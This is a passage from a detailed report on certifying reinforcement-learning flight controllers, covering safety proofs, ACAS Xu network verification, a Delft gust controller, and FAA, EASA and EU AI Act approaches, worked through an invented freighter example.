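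*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) applies this to an aircraft whose commands come partly from a learned policy and partly from a conventional feedback controller, with a filter limiting how far and how fast the control surfaces move. The proof links the learned policy's possible error, the strength of the disturbance and how strongly the conventional controller reacts. While these stay within their bounds, the aircraft remains in a certified region around its intended motion, even when the surfaces reach the end of their travel. Covering that case matters because X-15-3 broke up with its surfaces moving from stop to stop. But the proof needs a bound on the learning error, which someone has to establish for a network that may still be changing.

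The bounds also reduce performance, because a controller that must be safe against the worst imaginable gust will rule out many useful movements. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, addressed this with a real drone flying through a canyon, subject to external disturbances that were not known in advance. The software learned a model of the disturbances during the flight and adjusted its safety guarantee to match. They report that this allowed less restrictive training without compromising safety. However, the guarantee then depends partly on data that the drone gathered minutes earlier and that no one on the ground had reviewed.

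### Proofs about neural networks: the ACAS Xu case

Formal verification of a neural network proves that a property holds for every input in a range. It partly replaces the assurance that structural coverage no longer provides, because engineers can check the network's behaviour without tracing individual parameters.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics. Researchers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. A network uses the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft to pick one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". These networks were part of an early prototype, not an approved member of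 the ACAS X family.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verification tool of the same name and used it to check ten properties. Two concern an intruder directly ahead, where a network must never output "clear of conflict", and both held on all 42 networks tested. Four narrower properties each applied to a single network and held on it. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, after about four and a half days of computation, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. One property stayed unresolved and two failed. One of these failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked, but the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

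These properties all concerned a single output from a single network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) produced the first sound guarantees for the whole system but no complete proof. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then attempted a complete proof under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

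A backward analysis started from every possible near-collision, defined as a horizontal separation under 500 feet with no vertical separation, and checked whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. It usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. So a network can give the correct output whenever an intruder is directly ahead and still be part of a system that causes collisions.

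Bak and Tran obtained a proof for narrower conditions. They limited the unmanned aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and rounded the positions, speeds and headings before the network received them. Checking 3.7 million cases took about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the rounded version, and they found a failure in the original, unrounded version at 964 feet per second.

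Bak and Tran's comparison with simulation is probably the best evidence in favour of formal methods. An earlier evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for each of two kinds of encounter, under the same ideal assumptions as the proof. Batches averaged 17 failures when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one failure in 21 million encounters, when the vertical gap was closing. A manufacturer running one batch of the second kind would almost certainly have seen no failures.

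### A learned gust controller from Delft

The published result closest to the freighter is in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025), from Delft University of Technology. The paper simulated a flexible wing that can move up and down and twist, with one flap to counter turbulence. The controller issues 1,000 commands a second, and each takes 8 milliseconds to take effect.

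During training, a conventional predictive controller with a full model of the wing calculates which flap commands keep the wing inside its limits, and reinforcement learning chooses only among those. In operation, the software works without the predictive controller. It finds stored situations similar to the present one, blends their commands, and calculates how far the wing's next state could differ from the stored outcomes, which were already checked during training. In a hypothetical case where a stored outcome was 2 mm inside a limit and the next state could differ from it by at most 0.5 mm, the software accepts the command.

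Kostelac and colleagues compared three controllers over 1,000 simulated runs of 10 seconds, with turbulence in the first half of each. The effective angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the moving wing, largely determines the gust load. Its peak averaged 1.73° with the combined controller, 2.28° with the predictive controller alone and 2.18° with reinforcement learning alone. The predictive controller alone settled slightly sooner after the gust than the combined controller, in 0.83 seconds against 0.98. Reinforcement learning alone behaved much like the twitching ailerons in the freighter example, since its median change in flap command was the largest the actuator allowed. The combined controller's was 3.4% of that. They have not yet tested the controllers on a physical wing, and they list wind-tunnel experiments as future work.

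### One claim, from theorem to aircraft

Suppose the freighter's maker adopts a similar method and announces a proof that wing bending stays below the limit.

The limits in the Delft study apply to the wing's displacement, its twist and the flap, but not to bending at the root. The manufacturer would have to convert between displacement and root bending, and the conversion depends on how the load is spread along the wing. In a simple uniform beam, a load spread evenly along the length bends the root a third more than a load at the tip that moves the tip by the same amount. A displacement limit that is safe for one gust could therefore be unsafe for another. The proof also covers only the limits it includes, so policy B would have passed a perfect proof about bending even though it overloaded the wing in twist. When a network failed a property in the ACAS Xu work, someone had to judge whether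 the network or the property was wrong, which no theorem could have settled.

Moving from the model to the real wing is easier for a large freighter than for a small vehicle. *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) reports that simple linear models often describe the gust response of large commercial aircraft well enough if the gust is not excessive, whereas small vehicles often meet gusts as fast as their own flight speed. But the Delft proof also requires that more flap always pushes the wing's state in the same direction, and Kostelac and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every system. They list control reversal among the dangers of flexible wings, where a deflected surface twists the wing so much that the twist cancels or outweighs the surface's own effect. Lighter wings are usually more flexible, so the assumption is probably weakest for the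 lighter-winged version of the freighter, which needs the proof most.

A formal model can also reproduce a gap in the data used to build it. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal at least 60% of the time and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it succeeded 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in the zones. They then built a mathematical model from 5,000 further trials, and model checking also supported compliance, at 60.4% and 17.5 steps. But when they started the vehicle close to an obstacle, it succeeded 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps, failing both requirements. The formal check appears to have been mathematically sound, but it did not reveal this failure.

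A proof about a neural network may not hold for the software on the aircraft, because such proofs usually treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier that is correct about the mathematical network can be wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. No honest manufacturer would build such a network, and a flight computer that always performs its sums in the same order would avoid part of the problem. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can bound the rounding error, as another solution.

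Software verifiers are not yet good enough to solve this problem by checking the code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight leading verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, though they have improved unevenly over the years. Bak and Tran's rounding method avoids the difficulty by running the network on every possible rounded input, so the check uses the same kind of calculation as the network does in flight. This works for networks with few inputs, but it would not work for a gust policy that remembers 600 readings.

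The Delft controller stores its commands in a table and contains no neural network, so it avoids most of these problems. Its safety check needs an upper bound on how sensitive the wing is to small changes, but the software only estimates that sensitivity at every step by trying a tiny disturbance. A smaller problem remains because the estimate can be too low, and Kostelac and colleagues leave stronger bounds to later work.

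The proof does not apply outside its declared conditions. If the maker proved its claim for vertical gusts up to 15 metres per second and the freighter meets one of 18, the proof gives no assurance about the wing. The Delft software can at least detect that it has no suitable stored situation nearby. It then either applies a cautious default command or retrains on the current state to find a new one. Kostelac and colleagues expect this to be very rare because training covers the operating range densely. Retraining would nevertheless turn what the FAA calls a learned system into a learning one during a gust beyond the proven limit. The cautious default seems much the better choice for certification.

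A safety proof can also stop applying years after deployment. If an airline replaces the aileron actuators with a cheaper approved part that responds in 12 milliseconds, and the proof assumed 8, the theorem no longer applies to that aircraft. The software has not changed, so no software review takes place. Somebody has to know that actuator delay is now a safety assumption, and have the duty and authority to act when it changes. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* found that accountability and assurance after deployment are gaps in current practice, and that guidance for the operational phase remains vague.

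| Safety question | What controller work supplies | What assurance or governance must add |
|---|---|---|
| Was the limit right? | A controller that respects the limits its designers wrote down | Evidence that those limits cover every way of damaging the wing, and a decision about who sets them |
| Does the aircraft model hold? | An explicit list of assumptions, such as gust strength and actuator delay | Wind-tunnel and flight measurements of each assumption, including for worn parts and unusual loads |
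| Does the flight code match the proof? | A proof about the mathematical function, or about a rounded version that engineers can run case by case | Checks of the compiled software on the flight computer, and reasons to trust the proof tool |
| What happens outside the declared conditions? | Sometimes a check that detects the departure, and a fallback command | An estimate of how often it will happen, evidence that the fallback is safe, and instructions for the crew |
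| Who answers for a change? | At best, a proof that covers every version the learning can produce | A named organisation that must notice a broken assumption, redo the proof and obtain approval |

### How much work a proof removes

Researchers who work on guarantees can accept every row of this table and reply that the right-hand column would be much longer without the guarantees. With them, the maker has to defend a few statements about gust speed, delay and wing stiffness, rather than the behavior of a black box under every conceivable sequence of gusts. Aircraft engineers have measured such quantities for decades.

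Much of this reply is right. The ACAS Xu comparison shows that proof methods can find failures that millions of random simulations miss. If learning is restricted to a library of proven control laws, one proof about the safe set would cover all 18,000 monthly versions. This is the closest that controller research comes to answering the FAA's worry that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system. Conventional control engineers also rely on models with assumptions, so it would be unfair to reject a learned controller merely because its proof depends on assumptions.

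The reply is weaker where the consequences are worst, because a proof's guarantee is only as reliable as its least reliable assumption. Suppose the freighters meet a gust stronger than the proof covers once in 100,000 flight hours, and one such gust in ten breaks the light wing. The loss rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target for catastrophic failures. Over 18 million hours, the fleet would meet 180 such gusts and lose 18 aircraft, and the theorem would still be true because it doesn't cover those gusts. The maker can extend the proof to stronger gusts, but this leaves the controller less freedom to act, and beyond some gust strength no proof will exist.

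For the strong wing, where the gust policy only saves wear, a good proof with reasonable checks on its assumptions might carry most of the safety argument. For the light wing, the maker would need to support those assumptions with evidence about as strong as it needs for the wing itself. In both cases, a proof greatly reduces the testing the policy needs but does little to shorten the work of choosing the right limits. None of the controller research described here specifies who is responsible for keeping the assumptions true in service.

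## The regulators' view: fix the behaviour before approval

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) want the software to stop changing before they approve it, so that the whole fleet flies the version engineers tested. This is simpler than producing a proof that covers all 18,000 new versions a month. Both agencies also want the first approved uses of machine learning to be ones where a mistake does little harm.

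### The FAA's reasons for separating learned from learning AI

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out seven principles. The agency wants to keep AI within existing aviation rules, work on both making AI safe and using AI to improve safety, avoid describing AI as if it were a person, treat AI that has finished learning separately from AI that keeps learning in use, proceed in small steps, start with lower-risk uses, and adopt industry standards where they suit aviation.

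The first principle largely explains the fourth. The FAA used its existing rules for aircraft systems, such as section 25.1309, when software first entered aircraft designs. It expects those rules to be adequate for learned AI too, although applicants will need new ways to show compliance. For learning AI, it thinks new regulations may be needed, for example to require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

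The FAA's main safety concern is that a learning system may become worse than it was at approval, perhaps by learning from inaccurate information. Suppose a strain sensor on one freighter starts to read 20% low. A policy that trains in flight on a reward calculated from that sensor would score well with smaller aileron movements, because the wing would appear to bend less than it does. A frozen policy might also respond badly to the false readings, but replacing the sensor would restore its original behaviour. The learning policy would keep its altered parameters after the repair.

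Accountability is probably another reason to fix the behaviour before approval, though the FAA does not connect the two principles itself. The FAA objects to calling AI a copilot because this blurs who is responsible for safe operation, and it holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. Holding them accountable is easier when the design is fixed. If a freighter learns on one airline's routes, from sensors that the airline maintains, the designer could plausibly blame the airline for the resulting behaviour.

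In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA called assurance methods for learning AI a lower priority and expected them to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought authorities might harmonise methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. It labelled the roadmap Version I and planned to update it periodically.

### Low-criticality uses first

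The FAA uses the term "safety continuum" for the range of risk that society accepts, from scheduled passenger flights, where people expect the most safety, to experimental flights and drones. On a small uncrewed aircraft, level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control, so a learned flight controller could fly at an assurance level that covers only functions with minor consequences on a transport aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues also list cargo operations as a testbed. The roadmap does not mention cargo in this context, and the invented freighter, as a part 25 design, would face the same failure classes as an airliner.

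EASA has set a firmer limit and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will at first accept only applications that developers trained offline by supervised learning and that have no learned parts at level A or B. They attribute the exclusion of levels A and B to a lack of operational experience and accepted assurance techniques. EASA also refuses to lower the required level merely because the learned part is a small component of a larger system. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee writing a machine-learning standard also planned to leave out levels A and B, covering only C and D in its first edition, because its members had not agreed on guidance for the higher levels.

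The light-winged freighter would fail both of EASA's initial conditions, since its policy would probably need level A and was trained by reinforcement learning. The strong-winged version might need only level C, but its training method would still rule it out. The FAA has no equivalent exclusion, but its plan to write guidance for low-criticality functions first has much the same effect for now.

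Experience at level D will not show that a network is safe enough for level A. A clean record on a function that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours is almost no evidence that a network can meet a limit of once in a billion hours. Regulators and manufacturers can still learn from level D projects which evidence is useful, how to keep training records and how to check the converted network on flight hardware.

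### EASA's first proposal

In 2026 EASA provided comments for *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on how the new rules affect aviation training. It wrote that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". It expects learning to happen offline, with updates released through controlled and documented changes. EASA qualified the statement with "at this stage" and was describing a proposal, so this is current policy and could change.

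The proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning, the latter meaning that software finds patterns in unlabelled data, for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later extension, along with generative AI and systems based on encoded knowledge.

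The omission follows from the guidance EASA started with. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* bases the work on the agency's 2024 concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's concept papers concentrate on offline supervised learning and treat reinforcement learning as more complex. Much of the guidance concerns datasets, such as whether the labels are correct and the data represent the intended operating conditions. The gust policy has no labelled dataset, so EASA would have to write requirements for the simulator and the reward instead.

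The proposal is also only a general framework. Under the same rulemaking task, EASA intends to publish a second proposal, originally planned for 2026, that adapts the rules for each field of aviation, including the regulation on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of aircraft designs. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

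In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August. Until the rules are complete, the agency can handle early applications individually through special conditions and certification review items, which are documents it uses to settle novel questions on a single project.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

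The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other matters. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in a group of regulated products that includes some aviation products. The European Union kept this arrangement when it amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

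Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation. Under the wording reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as the response to those requirements. The Act would therefore affect a freighter's maker through aviation rules, and the maker would still seek approval from the aviation authority.

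The gust policy would probably count as a safety component on either wing. The European Union's 2026 amendment defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The policy meets both conditions on the light wing. It has no safety function on the strong wing, but a malfunction could still endanger the aircraft.

The original Article 108 did not cover all the relevant rule-making powers. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The EU called this a technical correction and said it should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, whereas the Act's own rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

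The phrase "taken into account" gives the Commission and EASA room to adapt the requirements. They can also be stricter than the Act, as EASA is on in-flight learning. The Act allows high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that developers limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs.

The table applies the two agencies' positions to the four versions of the freighter.

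| Version of the gust policy | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, trained by reinforcement learning | Learned AI. The applicant agrees the evidence with the agency for each project | Offline training is acceptable in principle, but the first proposal omits reinforcement learning and EASA initially excludes levels A and B |
| Frozen parameters with a memory | Learned under the main definition, but "adapts" under the footnote | Unclear |
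| Retrained on the ground | Learned AI. Each new version goes through safety assurance | Controlled and documented updates, with the same limits as the frozen policy |
| Learning in flight | A research topic that may need new regulations | Not permitted in certified environments |

### The ACAS X precedent

ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, shows that behaviour derived from a score can enter an aviation standard. The older system, TCAS, used rules that engineers developed by working through encounter scenarios. The FAA reports that the latest standards replace this approach with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The resulting logic was calculated before the system entered an aircraft and is fixed.

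In an invented example, engineers assign a penalty of 10,000 points to a near-collision and 10 points to an alert, since needless alerts distract pilots. Two aircraft are 20 seconds apart. Without an alert, the chance of a near-collision is 2%, so the expected penalty is 200 points. Alerting is better because it reduces that chance to 0.1% and the expected penalty to 20 points, 10 for the alert and 10 for the remaining risk.

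The computer then evaluates an earlier moment, when the aircraft are 40 seconds apart. An immediate alert would leave a 0.05% risk and carry a penalty of 10 + 5 = 15 points. If the system waits, there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft turns away and no penalty follows, and a 30% chance of reaching the 20-second situation, where the lowest penalty is 20 points. Waiting therefore has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, so the system should wait. The computer repeats this calculation backwards in time for every combination of positions and speeds, filling a table that the aircraft uses in flight.

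This method, called dynamic programming, looks for the actions with the best total score over time, as reinforcement learning does. But it calculates them from an explicit model of how aircraft move, whereas reinforcement learning estimates them through trial and error. Its results are also easier to examine, since engineers can look up what a table advises in any listed situation. The failures that Bak and Tran found came from neural networks that researchers had trained to replace such a table.

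ACAS X is good evidence that a cost function can be a legitimate source of safety logic if engineers fix and check the output before use. It is weaker evidence for the gust policy. A handful of numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, but the gust policy stores 600 readings, so it has too many possible inputs to list in a table. In an airliner, the pilot normally flies the avoidance manoeuvre, while the gust policy moves the ailerons directly.

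### The Collins altitude network

The Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes is closer to the gust policy in that its parameters have no individual meaning. The FAA settled the network's means of compliance in an issue paper, which covers a single project. Where a project needs special conditions, these record the resulting criteria for later applicants. The FAA plans to use several such projects to write general position papers on particular uses, and eventually advisory circulars. It intends to take part directly in AI projects because they are novel, and it wants applicants to disclose any use of AI early.

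The Collins issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for individual pieces of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network received no relief from assurance requirements for being a small part of a larger program. They consider the project proof that existing processes can certify machine learning, but they do not report how the function has performed in service.

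Engineers could presumably also check the Collins function on any flight by running the conventional algorithm it replaced and comparing the two answers. The gust policy has no reference answer to check against. The Collins function is an efficient substitute for a difficult calculation, which the FAA regards as one of three common scenarios to study first. The other two are recognising features in an image and perceiving the surroundings. None of the three is a controller whose behaviour comes from reward.

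### When a fixed policy meets new conditions

Freezing a policy keeps the software the same, but the aircraft and its surroundings can still change. Suppose the maker trained and tested the gust policy on wings with 95% to 105% of the design stiffness. After a collision with a ground vehicle, an approved repair leaves one wing at 88%. The parameters are still those that engineers tested, but the policy now controls a wing that none of the simulations included. A policy that learned in flight might adjust to the repaired wing within a few days, and losing that ability is the main drawback of the regulators' position. NASA's F-15 project used adaptive networks because engineers cannot foresee every kind of damage.

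The FAA accepts that fixed software can meet unfamiliar conditions. It requires the developer to consider the full range of conditions over the product's life, and it would handle any later conditions outside that range through the aircraft's continuing safety programme. It identifies innocuity, roughly the absence of harmful unintended behaviour, as the largest challenge for AI. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the stricter view that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Freezing a neural network's parameters would not meet that objection, because it does not make the network easier to understand.

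The regulators respond by calling for monitoring and controlled updates. Halldale quotes EASA's plan to require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The FAA expects in-service data to show deficiencies quickly and to help decide how urgently the maker must correct them.

Whether this is fast enough depends on how rare the problem is and how much damage it does. The 300 freighters make 600 flights a day. Suppose a new mountain route exposes one flight in 1,000 to an unfamiliar gust pattern, and the policy responds badly enough to cross a warning threshold in one of every 50 such flights. The fleet would record one warning about every 83 days. If retraining and assurance took four months after the first warning, the maker would need about 200 days to detect and correct the problem, and would expect one or two more warnings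 during those four months.

This is probably acceptable for the strong wing, because the bad responses cause some extra wear and the operator could switch the gust function off after the first warning. The light wing's structure depends on the gust function, so switching it off would remove needed protection, and the first event serious enough to notice might break the wing.

The unfamiliar gusts occur on 0.6 flights a day, so a monitor that compared sensor readings with the training range could flag them within about two days. It might not detect the repaired wing, because no sensor measures stiffness directly. The case for monitoring and updates is therefore good when the function is not critical or the change shows up in the readings. This is a reason to keep the limit on criticality for as long as regulators rely on monitoring to find gaps in the original evidence.

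Investigators can also learn more from each incident when the policy is fixed. If a frozen policy mishandles a gust on one freighter, they can replay the recorded readings through the same software, and the result applies to the other 299 aircraft. If the policy were learning in flight, they would need its exact parameters from that moment, and the other aircraft might not share the fault.

### When a memory passes as frozen

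Engineers can check a frozen policy by comparing a digital fingerprint of its parameter file with the approved one. A memory-based policy would pass this test on all 300 freighters even if the aircraft had begun to behave differently from one another, because the fingerprint covers the parameters but not what the policy has stored since approval.

How much this matters depends on how long the memory lasts. If the memory covers 30 seconds and the software clears it before each flight, the same sequence of readings produces the same commands on every aircraft with the same hardware. Engineers can then replay a flight exactly, which preserves much of the benefit of freezing, but they still cannot test every sequence.

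If the maker instead stored a running summary of how each wing had responded over the last 60 days, two freighters with identical parameters could come to behave differently over several weeks, much as two learning aircraft would. Data from the strain sensor that reads 20% low could influence commands for up to two months after a mechanic replaces it. Researchers have also trained networks that use their memory in place of a learning algorithm, so they improve at an unfamiliar task from one attempt to the next while their parameters stay fixed. Calling such a network "frozen" would be misleading, because its behaviour can still change.

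The comparison with an autopilot's memory is reasonable for a stored value with one known purpose and a fixed limit, but less convincing for a neural network's memory, where engineers may not know what the stored numbers represent. The comparison also does not resolve how EASA's exclusion of "adaptive or continuous learning" from safety-related systems, as Halldale reports it, applies to a policy that adapts without changing its parameters.

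A more useful boundary might depend on what the software keeps from one flight to the next. If it keeps nothing, calling it frozen seems fair. If it keeps values that affect control, the maker could treat them as part of the aircraft's approved configuration, set limits on them, record them for investigators and provide a tested way to clear them. The FAA has not set such a boundary, so an applicant would have to settle the question in an issue paper.

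## Assuring the training process or testing the finished product

Freezing a policy fixes the version that the manufacturer must show to be safe, but not the kind of evidence required. The manufacturer can document how engineers produced the policy, from the simulator to the checks at each stage, and can test the finished policy regardless of how it was trained. Every applicant will need some of each. EASA has built its guidance around the training process, but the FAA fears that a standard built this way will require too little scrutiny of the software that actually flies.

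### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*. The definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues describes planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in "a data-driven learning process". The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs not in the training data, and stay robust when inputs are noisy or unusual. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said that assurance should move to the data and to "the learning and its verification", and that the main difficulty is guaranteeing that training on a sample will carry over to unseen operational data.

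Conventional development follows a V-shaped diagram. Engineers work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft cameras, added a second V for the machine learning work, making the diagram a W. Their second joint project, in 2021, covered putting a trained model onto aircraft hardware.

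The steps are easiest to follow for supervised learning. Suppose the freighter also carries a small network that estimates bending at the wing root from accelerometer readings, as a backup if a strain sensor fails. The correct bending values came from test aircraft with extra strain gauges.

The maker begins by declaring where the network is meant to work. EASA uses *operational domain* for the conditions that the whole system faces and *operational design domain* for those that the learned part must handle. The network's domain might include airspeeds from 200 to 350 knots, vertical gusts up to 15 metres per second and any fuel load above 5%. The maker must also consider combinations of conditions, because a network that works at high speed or with full tanks can still fail when both occur together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026)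 derives the domain from the top down, first describing how people will use the system and then dividing the system into functions. The framework exists because EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

Declaring the conditions in which the network operates partly makes up for the lost traceability. An auditor cannot trace a single bending estimate to a numbered requirement, but can check whether the aircraft was within the declared conditions when the network produced the estimate. EASA's June 2026 draft calls these declared conditions, or domain, a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters.

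Engineers then collect data and check that they are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. They divide the data into a training set for adjusting the parameters, a validation set for choosing among candidate networks, and a test set that they keep back until the end. If they divide 40,000 readings from 200 gusts at random, readings from almost every gust will end up in all three sets. The network could then score well on the test because it was trained on readings from the same gusts. Dividing the data by flight avoids this.

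During training, engineers record how each version of the model was produced, from the raw data to the final parameters. EASA does not normally require them to qualify the training computers and software (formally show that they can be trusted) unless the maker wants approval credit for the claim that its training reliably produces a safe model.

Verification must include a quantified bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs. For a yes-or-no measure, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives one:

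true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

Here *n* is the number of independent test cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the network misjudges bending by more than 5% in 0.2% of 10,000 test gusts, and δ is 1%, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points. The maker can claim a failure rate of at most about 1.7%. The claim holds only if the test gusts are a fair sample of those the fleet will meet. EASA also wants requirements-based checks and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole domain, including its corners. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that statistical testing alone cannot provide this evidence because no finite test set certifies correctness over a very large range of inputs, which is why researchers turned to formal verification.

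In the last steps, the maker installs the network on the flight computer and the flight computer in the aircraft. It must document every conversion and show that none degraded the network. If it later changes the hardware, it must analyse which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Some errors appear only after integration. For example, the converted network might reproduce the original exactly in bench tests but give wrong estimates in the aircraft because another program sends it accelerations in feet per second squared instead of metres per second squared.

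EASA started a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find practical methods for the hardest of these steps. The project had funding from the EU's Horizon Europe programme and ended with a report in May 2024. Its consortium, managed by Airbus Protect, tested methods for judging data completeness, generalisation and robustness. The three aviation examples were transcription of air traffic control speech, the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks and maintenance inspection from images. None of the networks was trained by reinforcement learning.

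### A simulator, a reward and a way of exploring

The gust policy's engineers supply a simulator, a reward and an exploration scheme instead of a labelled data set. The exploration scheme makes the training process try actions that the current policy would not choose. All three can introduce errors that the data checks were not designed to catch.

The scenarios in the simulator come closest to a data set. Engineers choose the gusts, weights, fuel loads and faults, and before training they can check that the mix covers the declared domain. They cannot check in advance which wing movements the training will cover, because these also depend on the policy's commands. After training, they can record how often the final policy reaches each combination of bending and wingtip speed and compare this with how often earlier versions reached it. A combination that is common for the final policy but rare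 in its training history deserves extra tests. The maker has to repeat the comparison for every new version.

The reward needs a review against the written requirements, which should include any that engineers would normally leave unstated, such as the twisting limit that policy B exceeded.

Exploration is harder to review. A common scheme adds random noise to each command. Suppose the current policy responds to a certain gust with 5° of aileron, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2°. A command of 15° is then five standard deviations away, and training would try it about three times in ten million attempts. Training can still reach 15° gradually if 7° scores better than 5°, and 9° better than 7°. But if the intermediate movements score worse, it will probably never test whether 15° would save the wing when one aileron is jammed. An auditor can't detect this omission from the finished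 policy, but can detect it from the exploration settings and a record of the commands tried in training.

Training also depends on random numbers, so two runs with the same scenarios and reward can produce noticeably different policies. Suppose the maker trains ten policies using the same documented process, and three of them break the twisting limit in some gusts. The paperwork for those three would look the same as the paperwork for the other seven. This is probably the best argument against relying on process evidence for reinforcement learning.

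Choosing the best of the ten by validation score also tends to overstate its performance. If all ten are equally good, and luck in the validation scenarios gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points, the top score will on average be about 6 points too high. The maker therefore needs fresh scenarios for the final test, as in supervised learning.

The maker of the bending estimator can get more test data only by flying more, but the maker of the gust policy can simulate a million new gusts, which cuts the allowance in Hoeffding's inequality from 1.5 percentage points to 0.15. The extra simulation reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample but doesn't correct errors in the simulator, so the result is precise only about simulated gusts.

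EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, did not cover these questions. EASA described it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance. The June 2026 draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI, which is automation that may run without a person present. The addition of Level 3 could matter for the gust policy too, because no pilot could review aileron commands that last a fraction of a second. In September 2026, a month after comments closed, EASA still called the document a proposed issue in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

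According to the blog post, the draft bases assurance on the correctness and completeness of "data, scenarios or knowledge base", whereas earlier guidance concentrated on data. Scenarios are presumably reinforcement learning's counterpart to a data set. If so, EASA is right to include them, though a maker would still need criteria for the reward and for exploration. The questions EASA suggested to other authorities in September still cover how applicants selected and labelled their data sets, which the gust policy's maker could not answer.

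The blog post also describes EASA's "net safety benefit" proposal, under which an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower than usual, unless a failure would be catastrophic. Neither version of the freighter would gain much. A failure could be catastrophic on the light wing, and on the strong wing the policy mainly reduces wear, so the maker could claim little safety benefit.

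### A safety case for a trained policy

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Unlike a list of objectives, it requires the applicant to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such a case for a machine-learning component. Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the sources the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee considered for its standard. Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

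AMLAS has six stages, and at each one the engineers write down a claim and the evidence for it. For the gust policy they might look like this:

| Stage | A claim the freighter's maker would have to defend |
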